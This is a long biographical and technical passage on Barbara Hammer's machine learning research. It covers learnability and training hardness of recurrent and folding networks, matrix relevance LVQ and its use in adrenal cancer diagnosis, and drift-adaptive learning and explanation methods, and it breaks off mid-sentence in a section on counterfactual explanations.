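# Barbara Hammer's career in machine learning, from Osnabrück to Bielefeld

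## Proving what recurrent networks can learn, Osnabrück 1989 to 2004

Barbara Hammer (born 1970) is a German computer scientist who works on machine learning, in which programs derive rules from examples. She has held a chair at Bielefeld University since 2010 and leads the Machine Learning group at CITEC, the university's centre for cognitive interaction technology. Her specialities include trustworthy AI, lifelong machine learning and the combination of symbolic with sub-symbolic methods, according to *Barbara Hammer*, a profile by the Lamarr Institute, a German AI research institute. She began working on the last of these in her first years of research.

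Hammer was at the University of Osnabrück from 1989 to 2004. The fullest dated account of this period is TU Clausthal's press release on her first professorship, *Frau PD Dr. Barbara Hammer zur Professorin für Theoretische Grundlagen der Informatik* (2004). She studied mathematics and computer science from 1989 to 1995 and won the university's student prize in 1994. According to *Prof. Barbara Hammer*, a profile by the research training group RTG CAUSE, she received her diploma in mathematics with distinction and then worked as a research assistant in theoretical computer science until 2000. She received her doctorate in 1999, also with distinction, and won the university's award for the best doctoral thesis. Academia Europaea's *Barbara Hammer* also lists this award.

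In April 2000 she took over a junior research group called "Learning with Neural Methods on Structured Data". The science ministry of Lower Saxony funded the group and planned for it to run for five years. In 2003 she completed her habilitation (the German qualification to teach a subject independently at a university) on mathematical aspects of neural networks. She left for a professorship at Clausthal in September 2004, before the five years were up. She also visited Rutgers University in the United States in 1999, the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Bangalore in 2000, Pisa in 2001, and Padua and Birmingham in 2003.

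Hammer's CVs put her doctorate in 1999. The university's repository lists her thesis, *Learning with Recurrent Neural Networks*, as both submitted and published on 15 September 2000, but that is the date it was deposited. Springer published a 150-page book under the same title that year. The thesis examiners were Volker Sperschneider, with whom she had already written on the subject, and Mathukumalli Vidyasagar, the author of a textbook on the theory of learning and generalisation.

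### From sequences to trees

An artificial neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The simplest activation function is a threshold, which gives 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is a smooth version of the threshold. In a feedforward network, signals run one way, from input to output. Training means changing the weights until the outputs match the known answers on a set of examples, usually by gradient descent, which makes many small changes that each reduce the error a little. The trained network should also do well on cases it was not trained on, which is called generalisation. Researchers test this by measuring the error on examples kept out of training.

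A feedforward network takes inputs of one fixed size. Sentences and sensor readings come in all lengths. A recurrent neural network gets around the difficulty by reading a sequence step by step and carrying an internal state from one step to the next. Hammer and Steil, in *Tutorial*, a survey from 2002 that she wrote with Jochen Steil of Bielefeld University, gave the usual form in one line:

x(k+1) = σ(W · (x(k), i(k)))

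Here x(k) is the state at step k, i(k) the input at that step, W the weights and σ the activation function. The weights are the same at every step, so a longer sequence needs no new weights.

A logical formula has more structure than a sequence. In "p and (q or r)", the word "and" joins two parts, one of which has two parts of its own, so the formula is naturally drawn as a tree with "and" at the root. Chemical structures can also be represented as trees. Folding networks extend recurrent networks to such inputs. Hammer took them over from Christoph Goller's 1997 Munich thesis on automated theorem proving, and they are the main subject of her own thesis.

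The definition is recursive, and Hammer's *Approximation Capabilities of Folding Networks* (1999) has it in full. An empty tree gets a fixed starting code. Any other tree gets the code

g(label of the root, code of the left subtree, code of the right subtree),

where g is an ordinary feedforward network. A second feedforward network, h, turns the code of the whole tree into the answer. If every node has only one successor, the tree is a sequence and the folding network is a plain recurrent network.

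For example, suppose g is label + 0.5 × left + 0.25 × right, and empty trees have the code 0. Leaves labelled 2 and 3 then have the codes 2 and 3. If they sit under a root labelled 1, with the 2 on the left, the tree has the code 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.75. Swapping the leaves changes the code to 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.0. The code therefore depends on the order of the branches, which matters for a formula like "p implies q". But a single leaf labelled 2.75 also has the code 2.75, so every choice of h gives the same output for that leaf and the first tree.

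The first of the three questions in the thesis begins, "Is there always a better g?" In their 2003 tutorial *Mathematical Aspects of Neural Networks*, Hammer and Thomas Villmann of Leipzig explained where the questions come from. Anyone who trains a network has to choose an architecture, fit the weights and then trust the result on new data. So it helps to know whether the architecture can express the target, how long the fitting may take, and whether success on the training examples carries over to new data.

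### What a folding network can represent

Hammer's main positive result is that folding networks can approximate "in probability" any measurable function on trees, which is a very wide class. For any such function, any probability distribution over trees and any tolerance ε, some folding network has an error above ε only on a set of trees with total probability below ε. Two numbers are enough for the network to encode each tree.

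The proof works by packing each tree into two numbers. First, one picks a height that trees hardly ever exceed and ignores any taller trees. Next, one divides the range of possible labels into small intervals and numbers them, so that each label becomes a whole number. Then g joins these numbers as the digits of a single decimal, with the root first, then the left subtree, then the right. In a simplified version with 0 for an empty place, the toy tree becomes 0.1200300 and its mirror image 0.1300200. The second number in the code is the length of the digit string, and this length is needed for g to place the right subtree's digits after the left subtree's. Finally, h assigns the correct output to each code.

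This is an existence proof, far from a practical recipe. A full binary tree of height 10 has 1,023 nodes and 1,024 empty places, so even the simplified code needs 2,047 digits, while ordinary computer arithmetic carries about sixteen. The thesis also shows that a sigmoidal recurrent network can in theory compute any mapping, given exponential time, but that once noise disturbs the computation, its power falls to little more than that of a tree automaton, a simple device with finitely many states.

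Approximation "in probability" also permits large errors on rare trees. Approximation in the maximum norm is stricter and requires a small error on every tree. This is still possible for continuous functions on trees of limited height, but if nodes have two or more branches and g is continuous, the length of the code has to grow at least exponentially with the height.

The argument uses a task in which the root's label names one of the leaves and the correct output is that leaf's label. To solve it, the network must preserve every leaf in the codes of the root's two subtrees. By the Borsuk-Ulam theorem from topology, a continuous map from a sphere into a space of too few dimensions always sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. So if the codes are too short, two quite different sets of leaves get the same code, and the network must be wrong about one of them. A binary tree of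 height 10 has 512 leaves, so each subtree's code needs at least 256 numbers; at height 20, it needs at least 262,144. For sequences, the required code length grows only linearly.

When tree height is unlimited, folding networks cannot approximate some functions, even if the labels are plain symbols. They can still reproduce any tree automaton, as other researchers had shown, but the general theorem does not guarantee a correct answer on every large formula.

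### How many examples are enough

If the right network exists, PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", is the standard way to define whether a finite set of examples would lead to it or to something close. A class of functions is PAC learnable if some training method, given enough examples, will with high probability produce a function whose error on new cases is small.

A simple bound gives a feeling for the numbers. It comes from a set of course notes, the University of Notre Dame's *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), and covers the easy situation in which training chooses among finitely many candidates. With N examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between training error and true error is at most

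√((log(number of candidates) + log(2/δ)) / 2N)

for every candidate at once. Take 1,000 candidates, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The gap is then at most about 7.3 percentage points. A million candidates raise it only to about 9.4 points, while a hundred times as many examples bring the original figure down to about 0.7. Nothing in the formula depends on where the data come from, except that the new cases must come from the same source as the old.

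Networks with real-valued weights form an infinite class, so researchers use the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, instead of counting candidates. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, rules of the form "yes if x is at least c" can label one point either way, but they can never label the smaller of two points yes and the larger no, so their VC dimension is 1. A class of yes-or-no functions is PAC learnable for every distribution of the data exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

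The VC dimension of recurrent networks depends on the length of the inputs and grows without limit if the length does. One way to see why this might happen is to think of a single weight with endless digits as a table of answers, where a longer input lets the network read more of the table. Folding networks have the same problem, so Hammer (2001) concluded in *Generalization ability of folding networks* that no bound on their generalisation error can hold for all distributions, whatever the training method.

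Much can still be guaranteed if something is known about the data. Hammer developed two approaches, both extending existing methods from yes-or-no functions to general ones. The first divides up the input space, for example by the height of the trees. The VC dimension is finite up to any fixed height, and taller trees weaken the guarantee only slightly if they are rare. The second is applied after training. It uses a luckiness function, which measures how favourable the training data and the resulting network turned out to be, and gives a better bound when they are favourable.

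Both routes give explicit numbers of examples, and Hammer examined when these numbers stay polynomial. She constructed a learning scenario that requires an exponential number of examples, which shows that a problem can be learnable for a given distribution and still need too many examples to be learned in practice. In the same part of the thesis, she compared several versions of PAC learnability and settled an open question that Vidyasagar, her second examiner, had posed.

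In their 2003 tutorial, Hammer and Villmann called the bounds for recurrent networks "far from being useful in practical scenarios". The theorems establish that learning from examples is possible in principle, but nobody could use them to decide how much data to collect. They also don't explain why today's very large networks generalise at all, given that their capacity is far beyond what their number of examples would seem to justify. In newer work on this question, *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds for large feedforward networks that depend on the geometry of the data and the size of the weights, and do not involve the VC dimension.

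### How hard training is

The remaining question is how much computing time learning takes. Theorists study it through the loading problem, the problem of deciding whether a given architecture has weights that fit every example in a given set. Finding such weights is at least as hard as deciding whether they exist.

For a fixed architecture with threshold activations, including a folding network, the loading problem can be solved in polynomial time. But the exponent of the polynomial may depend on the architecture, and common training algorithms are general methods that are not tailored to a particular network. A fairer test therefore lets some feature of the problem grow, such as the number of inputs. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest had shown that the loading problem then becomes NP-hard, even for a network with just two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and output). A fast method for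 an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for a large family of well-known hard problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Blum and Rivest's proof was for threshold units, but practitioners used sigmoids. Hammer's *Training a Sigmoidal Network is Difficult* (1998) closed part of that gap. Her proof starts from set splitting, the problem of deciding whether items can be divided into two groups so that no triple from a given list lies entirely in one group. This is easy for items a, b, c and d with the triples abc and bcd, because b can go in one group and the rest in the other. With thousands of items and triples, no fast general method is known.

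Hammer translated each puzzle into a training set, with one network input for each item. The network must output no when a single item is switched on, and yes when nothing is switched on or when all three items of a listed triple are. A few extra points rule out unwanted geometric arrangements. If some weights fit all these examples, the signs of the weights at one hidden neuron show how to divide the items. Conversely, any solution to the puzzle gives suitable weights. A fast training method that always succeeded would therefore solve set splitting fast. The theorem requires two mild conditions, that the output weights stay below some limit and that every answer clears the boundary between yes and no by a fixed margin. The result also covers the hyperbolic tangent, the other common activation function of the time.

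In her thesis, Hammer extended the hardness results for threshold networks to any number of layers, and to the case where the number of inputs is fixed but the number of neurons in at least two hidden layers can vary.

*On approximate learning by multi-layered feedforward circuits* (DasGupta and Hammer, 2005), first presented in 2000, examines whether training is easier when a perfect fit is not required. Hammer wrote it with Bhaskar DasGupta of the University of Illinois at Chicago. They showed that even getting close to the best possible share of correct answers is NP-hard. For two hidden sigmoidal neurons, "close" means within a relative error of 1/2244, or about 0.04 per cent. The theorem therefore does not exclude a fast method that always reaches 99.9 per cent of the optimum, which would be enough for most users.

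DasGupta and Hammer's other result, which concerns mistakes instead of successes, is harder to dismiss. For certain threshold networks, it is NP-hard to guarantee that the number of mistakes stays within any constant factor of the unavoidable minimum, whether that factor is 2 or 1,000. All of these results are about the worst case. DasGupta and Hammer noted that people commonly train networks very successfully, using heuristics and many tricks. The proofs explain why no trick comes with a general guarantee, but they do not imply that training will fail on a particular data set.

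### Networks with small weights

In their survey, Hammer and Steil described a further difficulty specific to recurrent networks. Gradient descent has to trace an error at the end of a sequence back to its cause, but the error signal shrinks as it passes back through the steps, so almost none of it reaches a cause far in the past. They saw much of the research of the time as a search for helpful restrictions on the training method or the network.

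Hammer found one such restriction in the usual practice of starting training from small random weights. She and Peter Tiňo, of the University of Birmingham, worked out the theoretical consequences in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (2003). Tiňo had already seen the effect in experiments with other colleagues.

The key notion is a contraction, a step that always brings two states closer together. Suppose two copies of a network have read different histories, and their states differ by 2, the largest difference possible for a single neuron with values between −1 and 1. If both then read the same inputs and each step halves the difference, it falls to 1 after one step and to about 0.002 after ten. Inputs from more than ten steps ago therefore have almost no influence on the present state. In practice the network is a definite memory machine,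 a device whose output depends only on a fixed number of the latest inputs. Hammer and Tiňo proved that such a machine can approximate a contractive recurrent network to any desired accuracy, on sequences of any length. Conversely, a contractive recurrent network can simulate any definite memory machine.

Tiňo and Hammer's companion paper, *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives a usable condition for when the recurrent weights are small enough. Every step is a contraction if the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a vector, multiplied by the steepest slope of the activation function, is below 1. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so for a sigmoid network any stretch factor below 4 is enough.

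Because these networks forget old inputs, unlimited input length is no longer an obstacle to learning if the rate of contraction is fixed in advance. The networks are then PAC learnable for every distribution, which recurrent networks in general are not. But a task that depends on something fifty steps back lies outside the region where this guarantee holds, so training has to leave that region.

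In the companion paper, Tiňo and Hammer also warned that neat clusters among a trained network's internal states are no evidence that it has learned anything, because such clusters exist before training. In a contractive network, the latest symbol determines roughly where the state lands, the symbol before that determines where within that region, and so on, so the states form a fractal of clusters within clusters. Tiňo and Hammer derived upper and lower bounds on the dimension of these fractals and tested them on random networks with five recurrent neurons, which they fed 10,000 random symbols from an alphabet of four. The measured dimensions fell between the bounds. The analysis applies to the early stages of training, however. Other researchers had found that trained networks often develop more complicated dynamics, which can work better on long sequences, and the contraction theorem does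 not apply to those networks.

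## Building classifiers that people can inspect, Clausthal 2004 to 2010

On 9 September 2004 Edmund Brandt, the president of Clausthal University of Technology, appointed Hammer professor of computer science. The university announced her field as "Theoretische Grundlagen der Informatik", the theoretical foundations of computer science. Later CVs shorten this to "Professor for Theoretical Computer Science" on her group's page at Bielefeld University and "Associate Professor for Theoretical Computer Science" at Academia Europaea, which adds a rank missing from the German title. She held the post until 2010 and was also a guest professor at the University of Paris Panthéon-Sorbonne in 2005.

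In a statement for the university's press release, Hammer said that computers have difficulty with problems nobody can define with mathematical precision, such as reading a facial expression or understanding an ironic sentence. Neural networks can help, she said, but they often lack the safety and interpretability of symbolic systems, which reason with explicit concepts and rules. People can see a trained network's outputs but usually cannot easily tell how it produced them. Hammer wanted hybrid models that would keep the power of networks without this drawback. The folding networks of her thesis were one candidate, and she added that she had lately turned more to prototype-based methods, which she considered intuitive.

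The press release illustrated this with introns, stretches of DNA that carry no information for building a protein. The cell cuts them out when it copies a gene into messenger RNA, so a program that reads a genome has to find and skip them. Introns have some typical patterns but no exact logical description, so a program has to learn to recognize them from examples. Hammer reported that prototype-based hybrid methods, adapted to the structure of DNA, had given "very slim and efficient models" for this task.

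Hammer continued to work on recurrent networks, including a 2009 tutorial with Schrauwen and Steil, *Recent advances in efficient learning of recurrent networks*. But prototypes became her main line of research at Clausthal. They were also the subject of Schleif's 2006 Clausthal doctorate on clinical proteomics, the study of proteins in patients' samples. Schleif was an external student of Hammer's who worked for the instrument maker Bruker Daltonics, according to a CV published by THWS, a German university of applied sciences.

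### Learning from typical examples

The basic method is learning vector quantization (LVQ), which the Finnish computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen introduced. An LVQ model stores prototypes, which are typical examples of each class, and gives each new case the class of its nearest prototype. The user decides how many prototypes each class gets. During training, the program takes one example at a time and finds the nearest prototype. It moves that prototype a little closer to the example if their classes match and a little further away if they don't. The prototypes settle after many rounds.

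In generalized LVQ, a version that Sato and Yamada published in 1995, each training example pulls the nearest prototype of its own class closer and pushes the nearest prototype of any other class away.

For example, suppose a case with two measurements, (2, 1), belongs to class H. The prototype of H is at (1, 3) and that of another class, I, is at (4, 1). The squared distance is 1² + 2² = 5 to H and 2² + 0² = 4 to I, so the model wrongly assigns the case to I. A training step then moves H's prototype toward the case and I's away from it, each by a tenth of its gap to the case. This puts H at (1.1, 2.8) and I at (4.2, 1). The squared distances become 4.05 and 4.84, so the model now correctly assigns the case to H.

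Anyone who doubts an answer can look at the prototypes, which are in the same units as the data. A doctor could compare a patient's values with those of a typical healthy patient and a typical ill one. The method's weakness is that ordinary distance counts every measurement equally, so many useless measurements can outweigh a few useful ones.

### Learning the distance as well

While Hammer was still in Osnabrück, Bojer, Hammer and colleagues (2001), in *Relevance determination in learning vector quantization*, let training also adjust a weight for each feature, or measurement. If the prototypes in the example are back where they started and the first feature has weight 0.9 and the second 0.1, the distance to H is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 and the distance to I is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6. The model's answer is therefore H without any prototype having moved, and the user can see from the weights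 that the model relies mostly on the first feature.

Separate weights cannot express that two features matter in combination. Schneider, Biehl and Hammer (2009), in *Adaptive relevance matrices in learning vector quantization*, therefore replaced the list of weights with a matrix. The method, generalized matrix LVQ or GMLVQ, had first appeared in a Clausthal technical report, Biehl, Hammer and Schneider (2006), in *Matrix Learning in Learning Vector Quantization*. Michael Biehl and Petra Schneider worked in Groningen, and according to *Admire LVQ*, an overview of the method, much of its development took place in a Dutch-funded project. The distance between a case x and a prototype w is

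d(w, x) = (x − w)ᵀ Λ (x − w).

The diagonal entries of Λ are the weights of the single features, and the off-diagonal entries are weights for pairs of features. With 0.9 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the formula gives the distances 1.3 and 3.6 again. Suppose the off-diagonal entries are both 0.2 instead. The case differs from prototype H by (1, −2), higher in one feature and lower in the other, and its distance falls from 1.3 to 0.5. A case that differed by (1, 2), higher in both, would have a distance of 2.1. Deviations of the same size in each feature can therefore add more or less distance depending on their direction.

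Training adjusts the prototypes and the matrix together, by gradient descent. For each example, let d₊ be the distance to the nearest prototype of the right class and d₋ the distance to the nearest prototype of any wrong class. In the simplest version, the program minimises the sum over all examples of

(d₊ − d₋) / (d₊ + d₋).

This fraction lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the answer is right. In the example, it is (5 − 4)/9, or about 0.11, with plain distances, and (1.3 − 3.6)/4.9, or about −0.47, with the weights. To rule out negative distances, the program adjusts a second matrix, Ω, and computes Λ as ΩᵀΩ. It also rescales Λ after each step so that the diagonal adds up to 1. If all features have the same scale, a diagonal entry of 0.3 then means that the feature has 30 per cent of the total weight.

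Biehl and colleagues tested the method by sorting small patches of outdoor photographs into seven classes, such as sky, grass and brick. They trained on 210 patches with 16 features each and used one prototype per class. LVQ correctly classified 79.1 per cent of new patches with plain distances, 84.5 per cent with one weight per feature, 87.9 per cent with a single matrix, and 94.3 per cent with a separate matrix for each prototype. The last model had about 950 independent matrix entries, several times the number of training patches, yet it was only about two percentage points more accurate on those patches than on new ones. The comparison included only versions of LVQ, so it does not show how much accuracy a user would give up by choosing LVQ over a black box.

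The report also includes a generalisation bound for two-class problems, which continues Hammer's earlier work on learnability. Its main term is proportional to P²B³/(ρ√m), where m is the number of examples, P is the number of prototypes, B is the greatest length of an input vector and ρ is a chosen margin. A right answer counts fully only if the wrong prototype is at least ρ further away than the right one. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the term, while doubling the number of prototypes quadruples it. The number of features does not appear, which is unusual for a model with so many adjustable numbers, although B tends to grow when features are added. The bound leaves a constant unspecified, so a user cannot calculate from it how many examples to collect.

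### Diagnosing adrenal cancer

The best-documented use of GMLVQ is in medicine. Scans often reveal adrenal tumours by chance. Most are harmless adenomas, but a few are adrenocortical carcinomas, which only early and complete surgery can cure, and scans do not distinguish the two well. In *Urine Steroid Metabolomics as a Biomarker Tool for Detecting Malignancy* (2011), Arlt, Biehl and colleagues measured 32 steroids in 24-hour urine samples from 102 patients with adenomas and 45 with carcinomas. The patients came from six specialist centres, and their diagnoses were already known.

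The researchers trained GMLVQ 1,000 times, each time on a random 90 per cent of the patients, and tested it on the rest. At a suitable threshold, it correctly identified 90 per cent of the carcinomas and 90 per cent of the adenomas. When they used only the nine steroids with the highest weights on the diagonal of Λ, chosen afresh in each run, both figures were still 88 per cent. The smaller set was useful because a faster laboratory technique could measure only about ten steroids at a time. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, overfitted badly on all 32 steroids but did about as well as GMLVQ when given only the selected ones.

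However, 36 of the 45 patients with carcinoma already had metastases, and the review *How to Differentiate Benign from Malignant Adrenocortical Tumors?* objects that such patients pose no real diagnostic problem.

Bancos, Taylor and colleagues (2020) answered most of this objection with a much larger study, *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas*. They recruited people with newly found adrenal tumours before anyone knew the diagnosis, and analysed 2,017 of them from 14 centres in 11 countries. They had already trained GMLVQ on 15 steroids from 139 earlier patients. The treating centres did not see GMLVQ's results, so they could not influence the diagnosis. Ninety-eight participants turned out to have adrenocortical carcinoma.

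GMLVQ put 83 of the 98 people with carcinoma in its high-risk group, together with 157 people who did not have this cancer, so about 35 per cent of those with a high-risk result had it. The share was this low, even though the test had earlier been 90 per cent accurate, because fewer than 5 per cent of these participants had the disease, against 31 per cent in the first study. Even a low rate of false alarms therefore produced many of them. Using a tumour diameter of at least 4 cm as the only criterion identified 96 carcinomas, but only 20 per cent of the people who met it had carcinoma. Combining the tests worked best. Of the 106 people with a large tumour, a suspicious scan and a high-risk urine result, 81 (76 per cent) had the carcinoma.

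The urine test is not a general cancer test. It put only 7 of the 65 participants with other malignant tumours in the high-risk group, which is unsurprising because its training data contained only adenomas and adrenocortical carcinomas. Bancos and colleagues also noted that large and malignant tumours may be rarer outside specialist centres like those in the study.

Hammer worked on the method, GMLVQ, but is not an author of either study. Biehl is an author of both and Schneider of the first. According to the publication list at Academia Europaea, the features GMLVQ identified were the starting point for a patent filing on detecting this cancer. In their disclosure, Arlt and colleagues named Wiebke Arlt and Paul Stewart as its inventors and Biehl as a contributor.

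### When the weights mislead

The weights in Λ are easy to read but not always unique. In a two-class problem, GMLVQ usually measures distance along a single direction. *Discriminative Subspace Emersion from learning feature relevances across different populations* (2025), a recent application of the method, explains that each feature's weight is then the square of its coordinate in that direction. If the data contain the same useful measurement twice, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) classify every case identically. But the first gives all the weight to one copy, the second gives it to the other, and the third splits it evenly.

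Useless features can look important for the same reason. If a measurement unrelated to the classes appears twice, its copies can receive large coordinates with opposite signs. These coordinates cancel in every distance, yet both copies have a high weight. Real features are seldom exact copies, but strongly correlated ones have nearly the same effect, and which features stand out can then depend on the random starting values of the matrix.

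Hammer and her co-authors worked on this problem for years. *Regularization in Matrix Relevance Learning* (Schneider, Bunte and colleagues, 2010) dealt with a related fault, that training tends to discard too many directions in the data. *Regularization and improved interpretation of linear data mappings and adaptive distance measures* (Strickert, Hammer and colleagues, 2013) dealt with the ambiguity. Among all the matrices that treat the given data identically, the method selects the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. This removes the falsely high weights of useless features. It also makes correlated features share their weight, so if fifty features carry the same important information, each looks negligible.

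Later, at Bielefeld, Schulz, Mokbel and colleagues, including Hammer and Biehl, replaced the single weight with an interval in *Inferring Feature Relevances from Metric Learning*. They computed each feature's lowest and highest weight among all equivalent mappings with the smallest sum of absolute values. If two copies of a useful measurement have a joint weight of 1, each gets the interval from 0 to 1, which shows that either copy can matter but can also be left out. An indispensable feature has a lower limit above 0, and the two useless copies get 0 for both limits.

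These intervals describe one trained model, and a different model might perform equally well using other features. *FRI* (2019) therefore extends the idea to all linear classifiers that perform about equally well. Lövdal and Biehl (2024), in *Iterated Relevance Matrix Analysis (IRMA) for the identification of class-discriminative subspaces*, instead trained GMLVQ repeatedly, each time excluding the directions already used. On a standard set of 569 breast tumour samples with 30 features, the second model was practically as accurate as the first, and its two most important features had seemed irrelevant in the first model.

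For the adrenal test, the researchers checked the accuracy of the nine selected steroids directly and found that they were enough for a good diagnosis. The other 23 may still be relevant to the cancer. Steroids from the same metabolic pathway are likely to rise and fall together, so one may have a low weight only because another carried the same information.

### Readable models or explanations added later

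In Academia Europaea's publication list, GMLVQ is described as natively interpretable, meaning that people can inspect the model itself. The alternative is to train the most accurate model available, even if it is a black box, and explain its answers afterwards.

There is a good case for this. If a black box detects more cancers than a readable model, patients are better off with the black box. In images, speech and text, a single pixel or sound value means little, so a weight for each input would not explain much. Explanations added later also work for models already in use, and developers can tailor them to the person asking, since a patient and an engineer need different things. A readable model can also give false confidence. A matrix for 32 steroids has 528 independent entries, and even its diagonal takes expertise to interpret when features are correlated. The trial with 2,017 people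 is what justified trust in the adrenal test, and a black box could have gone through the same trial.

The main counterargument is that an explanation added later usually simplifies the model and may be wrong about how it reached an answer. GMLVQ classifies a case only by its distances to the prototypes, so a doctor who checks those distances is checking the actual basis for the decision. A trial also measures average performance, whereas someone inspecting the model may notice that it relies on an artefact of one laboratory's equipment before the model fails elsewhere.

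Whether to use a readable model therefore depends largely on how much accuracy it loses on the task. With a few dozen meaningful measurements and few patients, as in the first adrenal study, the loss may be small or nil, but neither adrenal study compared GMLVQ with a modern neural network. Hammer later worked on both approaches. Her group at Bielefeld also studied counterfactual explanations, which describe what change to an input would have changed a model's output.

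## Learning from changing data and explaining the results, Bielefeld since 2010

Hammer moved from Clausthal to Bielefeld University in 2010. According to the university's *Machine Learning Group*, her research group started work on 1 April as part of both CITEC and the Faculty of Technology. Her chair was in theoretical computer science until 2017 and has been in machine learning since. Short biographies, including one from Bielefeld University, often use the later name for the whole period. She won teaching awards in 2015 and 2021.

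Academia Europaea lists ten major publications for her, including one on a system that gives hints to students learning to program (2018) and one on a method that helps people control an arm prosthesis after its electrodes have shifted (2019). The learning theory of her Osnabrück years assumed that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, but in practice the source often changes, as when electrodes shift.

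### A memory for changing data

Such a change over time is called concept drift. In their 2016 paper *KNN Classifier with Self Adjusting Memory for Heterogeneous Concept Drift*, Losing, Hammer and Wersing defined it as a change in P(x, y), the joint probability of inputs x and correct answers y. This probability is the product of P(x) and P(y|x), and either factor can change. In real drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input may need a different answer. In virtual drift, only P(x) changes. The old answers remain correct, but other inputs become common, as when a camera used all summer first records snow.

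Drift can also be abrupt, as when a sensor breaks, gradual, as when one ages, or recurring, as with the seasons. Some earlier methods discarded old data when they detected a rise in errors. They could miss gradual changes, and they had to learn everything again when old conditions returned. Others adjusted continuously but recovered slowly from abrupt changes. Hammer and two researchers at Honda's European research institute, Viktor Losing and Heiko Wersing, wanted one method for all these situations.

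Their method, SAM-kNN, combines a "self-adjusting memory" with the k-nearest-neighbour rule. To classify a new case, the program finds the five most similar stored cases and chooses the most common class among them, giving closer cases more weight. Changing the model therefore only requires changing the stored cases.

The short-term memory holds the latest cases, say 400 of them. When a new case arrives, the program calculates the error rate it would have had using only the latest 400, 200, 100 or 50 cases, predicting each case from the ones before it. If the rates are 20, 12, 6 and 8 per cent, it keeps the latest 100, because the other 300 probably date from a time when different rules applied.

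Those 300 cases may still be useful later. The program deletes any that contradict the short-term memory, which means they lie close to recent cases but have a different label. It moves the rest to a long-term memory, which it checks for contradictions with every new case. When the two memories together reach 5,000 cases, it replaces the long-term cases of each class with half as many typical points. These points are prototypes, as in Hammer's Clausthal work, but here they are used to save space.

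For each prediction, the program uses the short-term memory, the long-term memory or both together, depending on which has been right most often lately. If the short-term memory was right in 94 of the last 100 cases, the long-term memory in 71 and the combination in 88, the program uses the short-term memory.

Losing and colleagues compared SAM-kNN with five other methods on seven artificial and six real data streams. Its average error was 12.39 per cent, against 20.97 per cent for the next best method, but it had the lowest error on only four of the thirteen streams. Its results were more consistent, with an error that never exceeded 22 per cent, while each of the other methods exceeded 44 per cent on at least one stream. For one of the real streams, a webcam recorded ten colourful buildings beside the Rialto Bridge in Venice over 20 days, and the programs had to tell the buildings apart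 by colour as the light changed. SAM-kNN was wrong 18.58 per cent of the time and the next best method 22.74 per cent.

The averages probably overstate the method's advantage somewhat. Losing and colleagues had contributed six of the thirteen streams, including three of the four on which SAM-kNN came first. The memory limit of 5,000 cases also hurt simpler nearest-neighbour methods, because they kept outdated cases. With a limit of 1,000, a plain window of the latest cases had an average error of 17.1 per cent on the real streams, close to SAM-kNN's 15.9 per cent. The method also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction, which restricts its practical use. A rain forecaster has the answer the next day, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake.

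The paper won the best paper award at ICDM, a leading data-mining conference. The public software toolbox scikit-multiflow includes the method, and companies have used the method to adapt driver assistance to individual drivers, according to Academia Europaea.

### Keeping explanations up to date

When a model keeps changing, an explanation from last month may no longer apply, even if the model's accuracy has not changed. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) describes a model that adapted to drift in a stream of electricity prices with no visible change in its performance. Fabian Fumagalli and Hammer, in Bielefeld, wrote the paper with Maximilian Muschalik and Eyke Hüllermeier of LMU Munich.

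They started from a standard measure of how much a model depends on a feature, which is how much the error grows when the feature's values are shuffled among the cases. If the error rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the feature's importance is 0.15. But shuffling requires a complete data set, and a data stream is never complete.

The incremental method handles one case at a time. The program makes each prediction twice, once with the feature's real value and once with a value from an earlier case. The difference in error is a new reading, which updates a running value:

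new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × reading

If the old importance is 0.15, the reading is 0.35 and α is 0.1, the new importance is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.17. An α of 0.1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but in practice it would make the importance fluctuate too much. Fumagalli and colleagues found an α between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable. With 0.01, which is roughly equivalent to averaging over the last 200 cases, the same reading would raise the importance only to 0.152. An α of 0.001 is roughly equivalent to averaging over the last 2,000.

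They also proved how close the running value comes to the true importance. If the model stays fixed, the expected gap is multiplied by 1 − α with each case, so with α = 0.01 less than 1 per cent of it remains after 500 cases. A smaller α reduces random fluctuations but slows the method's response. If the model is changing, part of the gap can persist, and its possible size depends on how much the model has changed.

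In one test with artificial data, the rule that determined the correct answers changed after 10,000 cases, from using salary and age to using education and age. The importance values reflected the change almost at once, whereas recalculating them at fixed intervals caused a delay. The model also relied on a person's commission, which neither rule used, because commission depended on salary in these data. Related features had caused a similar problem with the weights in GMLVQ. Both the importance values and the GMLVQ weights describe what the model uses, which is not always what determines the correct answer.

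If the inputs have drifted, replacement values taken from old cases can create combinations that no longer occur, which skews the results. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore recommended drawing the values mainly from recent cases in that case.

The journal version appeared in 2023, and the machine-learning conference ECML selected it as one of the best papers in its journal track. The four tested the incremental method without human users and called for experiments on how people deal with such explanations. According to Bielefeld University's publication list, they have continued to publish together, for example in a 2025 paper with Spliethöver and others at a computational linguistics conference.

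### The Alien Zoo

Hammer had already begun experiments of this kind with Ulrike Kuhl and André Artelt, both also at Bielefeld. They studied counterfactual explanations. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that an extra 200 dollars a month in income would have been enough for the loan. A program finds such an explanation by searching for the input x′ that minimises

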